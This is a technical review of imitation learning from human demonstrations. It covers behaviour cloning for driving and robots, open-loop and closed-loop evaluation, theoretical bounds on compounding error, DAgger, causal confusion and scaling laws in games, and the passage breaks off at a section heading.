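# Imitation learning from large collections of human behaviour: scale, safety and new abilities

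## How a machine learns by copying people, and how the result is tested

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone who can already do it. A car company might record people driving and train a computer to steer, brake and accelerate as they did. A robotics laboratory might record a person using a pair of remote-controlled arms to fold towels. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) lists robotics, driving, video games, medical treatment decisions and text generation among its uses. The paper's definition also allows non-human demonstrators, such as a slow planning program that a fast neural network learns to copy, but in robotics the demonstrator is typically a person.

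Showing a machine what to do is often easier than specifying it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a university textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), compares imitation with two alternatives. In the first, engineers write out what the machine should do in every situation, which becomes unmanageable as situations multiply. In the second, called reinforcement learning, they define a score and the machine learns to improve it by trial and error. This requires a score without loopholes, and practice that is expensive or dangerous when the learner is a car in traffic. Imitation uses recordings of a competent person instead, so it needs neither a score nor trial-and-error practice.

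### The training objective

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing a task. For each moment it holds an observation, such as a camera image, and the action the person took. A policy is the learned rule that turns an observation into an action; today it is usually a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats the demonstrations as questions with known answers: given this observation, what did the person do? Training then looks for the parameters θ that maximise

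Σ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ, θ)

where oᵢ is the observation at moment i, aᵢ is the person's action, and π(aᵢ | oᵢ, θ) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the formula in two steps. If the moments are independent of one another, the probability of reproducing all the human actions is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to compute and has its maximum in the same place. The independence assumption is false for any real drive, where each moment grows out of the last, and a good deal of the trouble with behaviour cloning starts there.

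Suppose a policy is given an image of a road bending left and must choose between left, straight and right. The person steered left. If the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.6, this moment adds ln 0.6, or −0.51, to the sum. Training changes the parameters so that similar images give "left" a higher probability. At 0.9, the moment adds only −0.11. At 0.01, it would add −4.6, so a policy is penalised most heavily when it gives a very low probability to what the person did.

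Real steering is continuous, so the network usually outputs one number and is trained to minimise the squared difference between that number and the person's. This leads to the same parameters as maximising the probability of the person's actions if the policy's probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction. However, when half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error steers straight into it.

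The objective does not take into account crashes, traffic law or whether the car reaches its destination. If the demonstrator cut a corner, the objective counts cutting it as correct. Santana points out that human demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily. A perfect copy would do the same. This is why Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that an imitator is not in general meant to outperform its expert, though they also review methods that try. Inverse reinforcement learning, another branch of the field, uses the demonstrations to infer what score the person seemed to be pursuing, then trains a policy on that score.

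### From one van to customer fleets

The history of imitation learning starts with driving. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, presented a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. He trained this first version on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes, without a human driver, and it followed a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. By 1991 the network was learning to copy a person at the wheel. Pomerleau reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that after about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the van could drive itself at up to 20 miles per hour. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, returned to the idea at the chipmaker NVIDIA with 72 hours of driving and a network of about 250,000 parameters. "End to end" means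 that one network goes from camera image to steering command, without separate hand-designed stages for finding lanes or planning a path. Since then, companies have begun to use recordings from customers' cars. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes how the American carmaker Rivian draws on millions of miles of customers' driving and sends the improved model back to the cars by software update. The driving network in *Improving While Deployed* (2026), which runs on production cars in China, has about 140 million parameters.

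A good driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so the recordings never show how to get back there. This problem was clear from the beginning. Pomerleau addressed it by shifting each camera image sideways in software to make 14 extra views from wrong positions, and adjusting the steering label for each. Bojarski and colleagues did much the same with two side cameras and artificial shifts and rotations, labelling each image with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. So even these classic examples of behaviour cloning used some steering labels that were calculated from geometry rather than recorded directly from a driver.

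### Where the demonstrations come from

The sources of human data differ most in whether they record the action. According to *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a robot demonstration contains commands that the same robot can execute, a video of a person contains only frames from which the action must be inferred, and a captioned photograph contains no action.

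Car fleet logs are among the most complete records of human behaviour. They can pair sensor readings with the driver's actions, on the kind of vehicle that will later use the policy. NVIDIA's open collection has more than 1,700 hours of driving, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. Logs do not contain the driver's reasons, and a company's log may be far from a random sample of driving. Rivian's onboard recorder, for example, selects and uploads the events that matter most for improving the model. Some logs concentrate on failures. For *Improving While Deployed*, researchers gathered 11,162 segments, about four million frames, in which a person took over from the driving network.

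In teleoperation, a person steers a robot remotely, often by moving a matching pair of arms or wearing a virtual-reality headset, while the system records the robot's camera images and commands. The recorded actions fit the robot exactly, but collecting them takes a lot of labour. DROID, a well-known robot dataset, took 50 collectors 12 months to produce 350 hours, according to *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026). *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) reached more than 3,500 hours on one type of two-armed robot, and *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) combined nine open datasets, simulated and real, into more than 11,000 hours. These totals are rough, since the Qwen report lists DROID as 500 hours rather than 350. Many recordings also lack data on force and touch, which determine whether a grip holds.

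Egocentric video is filmed by a camera on the head of someone working. Collecting it requires no robot, so datasets can grow much faster. The Egocentric-100K dataset contains 100,405 hours of manual labour, nearly 300 times as many as DROID. The number of hours does not measure variety, and Amirian and colleagues built a smaller collection of 10,124 hours around 12,227 contributors, who each filmed their own work in their own workplace or home. None of this video includes robot commands, so the hand movements still have to be converted into movements of a gripper with different joints. The video also does not show how hard the fingers press.

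Games provide the cleanest records of human behaviour. The software can log every screen and button press, restart from the same position and let the learner fail without harm. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that video games and physics simulators have become the field's main testbeds. Video of people playing usually doesn't include the button presses, so it has the same gap as egocentric video.

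Text can also be treated as a demonstration, with the words so far as the observation and the next word as the action. A written page omits what the writer was looking at, crossed out or knew to be false. Robot builders also use text paired with images to teach a policy what a cup is before it lifts one, but captions don't specify how hard to grip it, however many there are. Gao and colleagues cite one filtered collection of 1.4 billion image–text pairs.

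### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Researchers can test whether the copying worked in two ways. An open-loop test feeds the policy recorded observations and compares its predicted actions with what the person did. A closed-loop test lets the policy act, in a simulator or in the real world, and scores the results. Open-loop testing is inexpensive, repeatable and safe, and it measures almost the same thing as the training objective, but it doesn't account for how each action changes the next observation.

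Bojarski and colleagues expressed steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so that driving straight is zero. Suppose a network is off by 0.001 on a straight road, in the same direction in every frame. The squared error is one millionth, an excellent open-loop score, but the car is following a circle with a radius of one kilometre. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), it will be 2.8 metres to one side after five seconds, which is most of the width of a lane. This drift never occurs in the open-loop test because each new image comes from the human's drive, where the car is still in the centre of the lane. On the road, the network would have to detect and correct the drift from views that careful drivers rarely produce. Small mistakes can thus lead to unfamiliar situations and larger mistakes, which is known as compounding error.

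A policy can also earn a good open-loop score with a shortcut. One input to the first ALVINN was its own previous output for whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. This rarely changes from one image to the next, so the network could have been right nearly every time by repeating its last answer. Pomerleau fed in random values early in training so that the image was the only reliable guide. Open-loop scoring can also penalise acceptable driving, such as when a policy passes a parked van a second later than the human did.

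NVIDIA's simulator is a simple example of closing the loop. It took recorded video, asked the network for a steering command, calculated where the car would then be, and warped the next frame to match that position. When the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put it back. With six seconds charged for each intervention, the score was

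autonomy = (1 − 6 × interventions / elapsed seconds) × 100

so ten interventions in ten minutes gave 90%. On the road, Bojarski and colleagues reported that the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, leaving out lane changes and turns from one road to another. That sounds close to finished. At six seconds each, though, the missing 2% would be twelve interventions an hour.

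Closed-loop results in simulation can also differ from results in reality. The NVIDIA simulator assumed flat ground, which distorted cars, poles and trees, and the other traffic was a recording that could not react. Gao and colleagues describe a robot that learned to handle a cabinet in an exact digital copy of the scene and succeeded every time in simulation but only 25% of the time in reality. Real-world trials avoid this problem, but they are slow, and a human supervisor complicates the scoring. If an operator rescues the robot halfway and the robot then finishes, the attempt was assisted, and Gao and colleagues argue that the human and machine segments should be recorded separately. A fall in interventions is an improvement only if failures have not risen.

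### Scaling laws and human baselines

Much of the case for collecting more demonstrations rests on scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that relates error or success to the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing power. A common form for error is

E(N) = c + a · N^(−b)

where N is the amount of data, b sets how quickly the error falls, and c is a floor that more data of the same kind will not remove. With b = 0.1, ten times the data removes about a fifth of the error above the floor, and halving that part takes about a thousand times the data. "Law" is a generous word for this. The curve describes the runs that went into it, and its extension to larger ones is a forecast.

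A scaling curve also applies only to the quantity that was measured. Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (*What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, 2026) trained models on between 300 and 30,000 hours of egocentric video to predict the next frames from a person's movements. These are world models, which predict what an action will do, rather than policies, but the lesson applies to policies too. Predictions of both hands and objects improved with more data, but unequally. The best model placed the hands almost exactly where they belonged but got the shape of the paper they were folding wrong. When given a drawn skeleton of the person's arms and hands, a model trained on 1,000 hours predicted the hands better than one trained on 30,000 hours without it. Object predictions still levelled off at a far lower quality. The larger runs also used more computing power, so the curves do not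 isolate the effect of data.

A rising curve shows little about how good the machine is compared with people, and the usual comparison, a "human baseline", has at least three meanings. It can be the average person, which for driving includes people who are drunk, tired or newly licensed. It can be an expert. Or it can be the demonstrators themselves, and only this comparison shows whether the machine has surpassed the people it learned from. The differences between these baselines can be substantial. NVIDIA's drivers had instructions to stay fully attentive, so a perfect copy of them might well drive better than the average motorist without being any better than the drivers it copied. In robotics, demonstrators often do worse than they would with their own hands because they are operating a robot remotely. In one large data-collection project that Gao and colleagues describe, remote operators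 succeeded in 82% of attempts, so a robot that matched them would still fall short of a person doing the task by hand.

Results from machines in public use are also hard to interpret because most of these machines have learned from more than imitation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis observe that developers often use behaviour cloning to get a reasonable first policy and then improve it by other means. Rivian follows its end-to-end training with reinforcement learning toward safe and smooth driving, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* contrasts with "pure imitation". The developers in *Improving While Deployed* started from expert driving, then trained a separate scoring model on human takeovers and used it to choose better targets for the driving network. The crash rate of such a car reflects all of its training, as well as the human supervisor if there is one, so the rate alone is not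 enough to determine what imitation contributed.

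## What the mathematics says about data and accumulating error

Theorists can isolate the effect of imitation by assuming a learner that has only demonstrations. They have mostly studied how fast small copying mistakes add up over a long task and how many demonstrations it takes to limit them. Their results for error growth range from almost none to exponential, depending on what they assume about the task and the policy.

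### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task takes T steps, a number that theorists call the horizon, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Write J(π) for the total cost that a policy π can expect, and π* for the demonstrator's own policy. This literature calls the demonstrator the expert, however good or bad. The trained policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε per step, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. An open-loop test estimates roughly this quantity. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the policy's disadvantage can grow with the square of the horizon:

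J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal derivation. For the first mistake to come at step t, the policy must get t − 1 steps right and then one wrong, which has probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). Assume the worst: the policy is lost from then on and pays the full cost for all T − t + 1 steps that remain. The expected extra cost is then

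Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1), summed from t = 1 to T

Since (1 − ε) is at most 1, the sum is at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or εT(T + 1)/2, which is never more than T²ε.

A minute of driving at ten decisions a second has T = 600 steps. If the policy differs from the driver on one decision in 10,000, then ε = 0.0001, T²ε is 36, and the sum itself comes to about 18 lost steps. If each mistake spoiled only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be Tε, or 0.06 steps. The chance of making any mistake in that minute is about 6% in both cases. The difference is in how many steps each mistake spoils, which the open-loop score doesn't measure.

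Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. This is the worst case, which some artificial problems reach, but a car that drifts a few centimetres can usually recover.

### DAgger: labels for the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting data where the policy goes instead of where the expert goes. They called the method DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation:

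1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can share control in the early rounds so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with situations a better policy would never reach.

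To see why this helps, imagine runs in which the policy controls the first t steps and the expert finishes. At t = 0 the expert does everything, and at t = T the policy does. Raising t by one replaces a single expert action with a policy action. This changes nothing unless the two disagree, and they do so with average probability ε, now measured on the policy's own situations. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Adding up the T replacements gives

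J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The value of u depends on how easily the expert can recover from a mistake. If the expert can undo any single mistake in five steps, the bound in the driving example is 5 × 0.06 = 0.3. If one wrong action is fatal, u is about 600 and the bound returns to 36. DAgger therefore helps far more on a wide road than at a cliff edge. Its guarantee also requires that some policy in the chosen class can match the expert across all the situations collected, and the number of rounds needed grows roughly with uT.

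In practice, Ross and colleagues needed fewer. They trained a linear controller to steer a kart in the video game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space, using about 1,000 data points from one lap per round. With plain behaviour cloning, adding more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed a recovery. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off by the fifteenth round. Their Super Mario Bros. test, which used a planning program as the expert, gave a similar result. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy never learned what to do when pressed against one, and more expert play did not help. These were very small models, and a linear controller's failure to improve is weak evidence about a large network, but the expert data would lack these recoveries whatever model was trained on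 it.

DAgger is still in use. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) use it to train language models that write software, with a stronger model rather than a person as the teacher.

### From error rates to numbers of demonstrations

Both bounds hold for a given ε. To find the effect of more data, theorists have to work out how ε, or the final cost, falls as the number of demonstrations n increases.

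Rajaraman and colleagues did this for the simplest case, a "tabular" problem with a finite list of states S, where the learner stores a separate action for every state at every time step. Behaviour cloning then errs only in states that never appeared in the demonstrations at that time step. On average, these make up at most about |S|/n of the states the expert encounters, where |S| is the number of states. Substituting this for ε in the quadratic bound shows that the policy falls short of the expert by at most about |S|T²/n.

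They also proved that no method can do better in general. In their worst-case problem, the expert's action leads to a fresh random state, and any other action leads to a dead end with no reward for the rest of the run. Many states are so rare that n demonstrations will probably miss some of them. Asking the expert questions along the way, as DAgger does, doesn't help, because a learner that leaves the expert's path is stuck in the dead end and learns nothing more. This agrees with the DAgger bound, since a single mistake here can lose nearly all the reward. Having an exact simulator of how actions change the state does help, reducing the T² in the upper bound to T^1.5.

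For more than a decade, then, the theory suggested that plain cloning was a poor choice for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argued that the earlier analysis had been too pessimistic. They studied cloning with the log loss, which is the log-probability objective from the previous section with its sign reversed. Let Π be the set of policies that training can choose from, and R the largest total reward that a run can earn. If the expert is deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation, then with probability 1 − δ the policy falls short of the expert by at most

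8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon, T, does not appear explicitly in the bound. If the only reward is a single point for finishing the task, the maximum total reward, R, is 1 and the length of the task doesn't matter. If every step can earn a point, R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T².

The key step in the proof is to compare whole runs instead of single steps. If the policy and the expert start in the same state with the same random draws, their runs are identical until the first moment at which they would act differently. The chance that they disagree at some point is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so an error measured on the expert's runs carries over to the policy's runs without growing. Long demonstrations also expose bad candidate policies sooner. A policy that departs from the expert at some point in 1% of runs will probably be caught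 within a few hundred demonstrations, whether a run has 60 steps or 6,000.

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 99% confidence, the bound for a one-point task is 0.015. But for NVIDIA's 2016 driving network, with 250,000 parameters at 16 bits each, log |Π| is about 2.8 million, and the bound exceeds the one point available until n passes 22 million. There are more refined ways to measure the size of a policy class, but the theorem is a better guide to how error changes with n and T than to how large the error is.

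A stochastic expert, who passes a parked car sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, is a more realistic model of human drivers. The main rates, omitting constants and minor logarithmic factors, are as follows.

| Expert and policy class | At most 1 point per run | Up to 1 point per step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, same parameters at every step | log\|Π\| / n | T · log\|Π\| / n |
| Stochastic, same parameters at every step | √(log\|Π\| / n) | T · √(log\|Π\| / n) |
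| Deterministic, separate rule for each step (Π₁ = rules for one step) | T · log\|Π₁\| / n | T² · log\|Π₁\| / n |

Halving the shortfall takes twice as many demonstrations if the expert is deterministic and four times as many if the expert is stochastic. In the worst stochastic case, when each step is worth one point, the number of demonstrations needed grows with T². The fourfold requirement depends on how much the expert's random choices affect the outcome. If passing on the left and passing on the right work equally well, the requirement falls back to twice as many, up to a logarithmic factor.

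The last row of the table reconciles this with the tabular lower bound. Rajaraman and colleagues allow an unrelated rule at each time step, so the learner has T rules to learn, which restores the missing factor of T. A driving network uses the same parameters at every step, and Foster and colleagues observe that virtually all practical imitation learning does the same. They also proved that with shared parameters, no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on the log-loss rate for every policy class, though they constructed problems where interaction helps enormously. In one of these, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but a wrong first action is easy to correct at the second step.

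All this assumes that the policy class contains the expert's policy. A camera-only network, for example, cannot represent the policy of a human driver who responds to the sound of a siren. Such a mismatch leaves an error that no number of demonstrations can remove, and in the standard analysis this error is again multiplied by T. Foster and colleagues found that longer runs barely changed the learner's shortfall for a simulated walker and an Atari game. The shortfall rose with length in a bracket-matching task, where longer sequences need a more complex policy. The experts in these experiments were neural networks, and each learner had the same architecture as its expert, which guaranteed that the assumption held. Nobody can arrange this when the experts are people.

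### Why steering differs from choosing words

The whole-run argument works only if the policy exactly matches the expert most of the time. That is a reasonable requirement when the action is a chess move or a word. But a steering angle of 3.101 degrees does not exactly match one of 3.1, so a policy that outputs angles disagrees with the driver at practically every step, however good it is.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that this difference can be severe. It considered systems that look easy because disturbances die away exponentially by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic. For some of these systems, every smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone has an error in use that exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with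 T. Exponential growth soon overtakes quadratic growth. If each step enlarges a deviation by 5%, a one-millimetre deviation grows to 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

The proof uses two possible worlds that no learner can tell apart from the demonstrations alone. The expert's reactions in the first world keep that world stable but would destabilise the second, and vice versa. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate the expert. Any smooth policy that does imitate the expert will amplify small errors in one of the two worlds. The result applies to every algorithm that learns only from expert data. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually performed better than all the learned policies.

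Robot builders were already using some of the methods that can limit accumulating error. One is action chunking, where the policy chooses its next several actions and carries them out without taking new observations. In a stable system, deviations fade while the policy is not reacting to them. Another is the diffusion policy, which refines random noise into an action and can represent several distinct options. In the same simulation, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a diffusion policy did better than cloning with squared error, and that chunks of four or eight actions improved it further.

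A third way to limit compounding error is to use broader data. Plain cloning works with limited compounding if the expert's recorded runs are spread widely enough over the possible states and the expert's reactions keep the system stable. Pomerleau's shifted camera images, with steering labels that led back to the lane, look like an early, informal version of this remedy. If the system is unstable to begin with and the data lack this spread, exponential growth in error is unavoidable for any method that learns only by observing the expert. These are also worst-case results, and the simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' tests has continuous actions, yet its error did not grow with the horizon.

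Many robot policies round each action to one of a fixed set of values, so that a network built to predict words can predict actions in the same way. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) analyses this practice. If a steering range of 60 degrees is divided into 256 equal bins, rounding changes an angle by at most 0.12 degrees. The log-loss guarantees then apply to the choice of bin. But the demonstrations show what happened after the driver steered at the exact angle, while the deployed car steers at the rounded one. Collecting more demonstrations does not remove this mismatch, which shrinks only with finer bins.

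Whether rounding errors build up depends on two conditions. The first is stability. If the effect of an old error shrinks by a tenth at every step, a constant rounding error adds up to at most ten times its single-step effect, however long the drive. The second is a kind of smoothness, in which a small change in the situation changes the probabilities of the bins only a little. When both conditions hold, the loss from rounding grows polynomially with the horizon, not exponentially. Equal bins tend to preserve this smoothness, but Cao and Xie show that a learned rounding scheme can violate it and cause large losses in use, even if its average error on the demonstrations is tiny.

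### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also predict the human's action from something that accompanies the action but does not cause it. De Haan and colleagues called this causal confusion in 2019, and Foster and colleagues cite that paper among the evidence that cloning is unstable in practice.

In an hour of driving recorded ten times a second, a driver might brake 20 times. If a policy's inputs include the previous action, or something that reveals it, the policy can simply repeat that action. It would then be wrong only in the 40 of 36,000 frames where braking starts or ends, so it would match the driver 99.9% of the time. But when controlling the car, it would never begin to brake, because it would keep repeating its own previous action.

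Ten times as much driving would leave that score at 99.9%, but it would also contain ten times as many moments when braking begins. If the camera shows what the driver reacted to, a policy that uses the real cause will fit those moments better than one that repeats the last action. With enough data and a network able to represent that policy, training should eventually favour it. If the driver reacted to something the recording doesn't show, no policy can predict the start of braking from the inputs, and repeating the last action stays close to the best available fit at any scale.

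Statisticians call such a missing influence a hidden confounder when it affects both the action and the outcome. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a learner that does not know the date may conclude that raising prices increases sales. One remedy is to use a variable that changes the action without directly affecting the outcome, such as the price of fuel, which changes ticket prices but not the demand for travel. For imitation, Shao considers experts who can see some of what the records leave out, and the learner infers this missing information from the history of each run. Both approaches need assumptions about where the data came from, and a larger dataset does not remove that need.

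### Policies that learn when to stop

Every guarantee so far assumes that the machine will work under the same conditions as the demonstrations. If a car trained on dry roads drives on ice, its actions have different effects and it may reach situations that appear nowhere in the data. Even infinitely many dry-road demonstrations would not determine what the expert would do in those situations.

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) allow the policy to stop early. The learner has ordinary demonstrations from the training environment and recordings of the same expert in a new environment. The new recordings don't include the expert's actions, much like dashcam video from another city. The learner must rarely stop in the training environment, and it must perform nearly as well as the expert in the new environment until it stops.

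For deterministic policies, the algorithm first finds the policies that fit all the demonstrations. It picks one to act and a few others as validators. At every step it compares their choices, and it stops at the first disagreement because the demonstrations no longer determine what the expert would do.

Only a few validators are needed, and their number depends neither on the length of the task nor on the size of the pool of policies. Suppose K validators and one challenger are all drawn at random from that pool. By symmetry, the chance that the challenger is the first of the K + 1 to disagree with the acting policy is at most 1/(K + 1), which is 1% with 99 validators. An argument from game theory extends this to every policy in the pool, including the expert's own. With similar numbers of recordings from both environments, the stopping rate and the shortfall both fall as √(log|Π|/n), again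 without a factor of T when the total cost of a run is limited.

The guarantee does not cover what happens after the policy stops. Goel and colleagues give the example of a car that pulls over safely in a blizzard, but the car must still manoeuvre on the icy road to pull over. The limit on how often the policy stops applies only to the training conditions, so a car that never moved in the new city would still satisfy it.

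### Predictions about adding data

The theorems predict that more demonstrations of the same kind reduce error along a curve like the scaling law in the previous section. The part of the error that data can remove shrinks as 1/n or 1/√n, and a floor remains from rounding, missing inputs and a policy class that doesn't contain the human's policy. The theorems don't predict how high the floor is for any real car or robot, or how soon the curve reaches it. Real networks may also improve more slowly than 1/√n, since training does not always find the best policy in the class.

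In several of these results, the variety of the data matters more than the number of hours recorded. Extra laps by the expert did not help the kart, but a few laps of labelled mistakes did. Spread-out demonstrations can also rule out the exponential growth in error that affects narrow ones. A company that doubles its fleet data by recording the same commutes again therefore does not get the full benefit of doubling n.

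All the guarantees limit only how much worse the policy can do than its own demonstrators. The policy could do better, and a separate theorem gives conditions for that, but these guarantees give no reason to expect it.

Safety is the hardest case because crashes are rare. If each one-mile drive is a demonstration, scored 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the log-loss bound for a deterministic driver and a million candidate policies requires about 150 million miles of demonstrations to guarantee less than one extra crash per million miles. For a policy class the size of NVIDIA's 2016 network, counted as before, it requires about 22 trillion miles. A real policy may well be that safe with far less data, but showing this would require counting its crashes.

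## Scaling experiments in games, and imitators that beat the players they copied

Failure in a game is harmless and the score is recorded automatically. Games are therefore a good place to check whether a policy that predicts its demonstrator better also plays better, and whether prediction and play both keep improving with scale.

### Prediction and score in Atari and NetHack

Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, measured both quantities in eight Atari games and in NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that builds a new dungeon for every player. The demonstrations came from programs rather than people. In the Atari games the demonstrator was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and in NetHack it was AutoAscend, a program of hand-written rules. Because programs can play continuously, the researchers could record about a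 billion moments for each Atari game and 55 billion for NetHack.

A fixed amount of computing power can pay for a larger network or for more examples. At each of several budgets, Tuyls and colleagues trained networks of many sizes. The smallest could not represent what the expert did, and the largest had seen too few examples when the budget ran out, so the lowest loss came from a size in between. Across budgets, these best points followed power laws. With C for computing power, N for the number of parameters and D for the number of examples, the NetHack results were

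N ∝ C^0.61 and D ∝ C^0.39

so ten times the computing power calls for a network about four times as large and two and a half times the data.

The researchers then let every policy play, for 100 games each in Atari and at least 500 in NetHack. The best average score R at each budget also followed a smooth curve,

R = 1 / (a · C^(−g) + b)

where a, b and g are fitted numbers. As C grows, the score approaches 1/b and stops rising. In every game, lower loss went with a higher score.

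In Atari, the curves rise to the expert's average score and flatten there. The trained policies reached that score in every game except Space Invaders. For NetHack, the researchers used their formulas to plan larger runs. The loss matched the forecast almost exactly, and the scores were slightly better than forecast. The best agent averaged 7,784 points with the game's "human monk" character, compared with 4,504 for the best earlier agent that had learned only from recordings. AutoAscend, the program it copied, averaged 17,274 in the recordings, more than twice as much, and the fitted curve levels off well before it reaches that score.

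Missing information may explain part of this gap. AutoAscend tracks the whole game, and the policy's predictions kept improving as its memory grew to 4,096 steps. The predictions also improved when the policy's input included the player's inventory, which AutoAscend uses and earlier imitation experiments had often left out. Even a perfect copy of AutoAscend would play poorly by human standards, since the average human score is around 127,000.

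These are the cleanest game scaling laws available, but each describes a learner copying a single teacher that plays consistently and never tires. The games also award points throughout play. In a game that awards points only for winning, the score could stay at zero long after the loss starts to improve.

### Why the exponents differ

In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) used 8.6 years (about 75,000 hours) of human play from the four-against-four combat game Bleeding Edge. They trained policies to predict the player's next action and world models to predict the next image. Some networks received each image as 256 or 540 tokens (separate codes), and others received it as a single list of numbers. The best way to divide extra computing power depended on all of these choices.

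| What the network predicts | Form of each image | Best model size grows as | Best amount of data grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next image | 256 tokens | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Next image | 540 tokens | C^0.62 | C^0.37 |
| Player's action | 540 tokens | C^0.32 | C^0.68 |
| Player's action | One list of numbers | C^0.66 | C^0.34 |

With ten times the computing power, the policy in the third row needs 4.8 times the data and a network twice as large, while the policy in the last row needs 2.2 times the data and a network 4.6 times as large. Part of this difference arises because the third row required a different curve-fitting method. When Pearce and colleagues applied that method to the last row, that row's model-size exponent fell from 0.66 to 0.47.

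The researchers traced the rest to how much feedback each example gives. A moment of play takes up 556 tokens, 540 for the image and 16 for the action. A world model is trained to predict the image tokens, which are 97% of the total, while a policy is trained to predict only the action tokens, the other 3%. Actions are also ambiguous, since a player may run straight ahead to escape an enemy or to chase one. To test this explanation, they trained small networks to predict the next character in Shakespeare. When they scored only one character in 16, and the networks had to predict only which of two random groups it belonged to, the exponent for model size fell from 0.63 to 0.15. The last row of the table differs because a policy that receives one input per image, instead of hundreds, does far less computation per action. A small network of this kind reaches its limit sooner, so extra parameters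 help more.

A scaling exponent from one architecture is a poor guide to another, so even within a single game there is no general answer to how many more hours of human data a developer needs.

None of these policies played Bleeding Edge for a score. To justify relying on loss, Pearce and colleagues reanalysed the Atari and NetHack results and found correlations between loss and score stronger than −0.94 in every game they plotted. They argue that loss is a good guide when no example repeats during training, because the network then cannot simply memorise. But the demonstrators in those games were machines, so the correlation may not hold for human demonstrators.

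### Better prediction without better play

A counter-example comes from Klask, a table game in which two players use magnets under the board to move pegs and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, used a robotic version and a simulation of it. Their demonstrator was again a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which they cloned from 80,000, 250,000, 1 million and 5 million recorded steps, training five networks at each dataset size.

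With more training data, the networks predicted a larger share of the variation in the expert's commands on unseen expert states (R² rose from 0.44 to 0.57, 0.62 and 0.67). In play, all four groups stayed about 0.015 goals per episode behind the expert, with overlapping confidence intervals. With 60 times the data, the policy touched the ball more and reacted more, but its results did not measurably improve. Sohm and colleagues attribute this to compounding error. A separate policy, cloned from 27 minutes of human play, showed a clear symptom of such error. Its peg drifted to the edge of the board, where the human players' pegs rarely were, and stayed there.

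Compounding error is one of several explanations that fit the evidence. The network had two layers of 64 units, only a few thousand parameters, and the researchers did not enlarge it as the data grew. They also describe setting all velocity readings to zero throughout their cloning experiments, because in the human recordings those readings revealed the action the network had to predict. If this included the scaling runs, the network lacked information about the ball's direction that its demonstrator had, and more data would not fix that. The gap is also small, about one goal in 67 episodes of at most five seconds each, so a modest improvement could be hidden by random variation.

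The largest dataset in this experiment was 200 times smaller than those for the Atari games, so the two results do not contradict each other. The experiment still shows that an open-loop score can rise by half without any visible improvement in play. A developer who reports only prediction error therefore has not shown that the agent plays better.

### Learning from recordings of people playing

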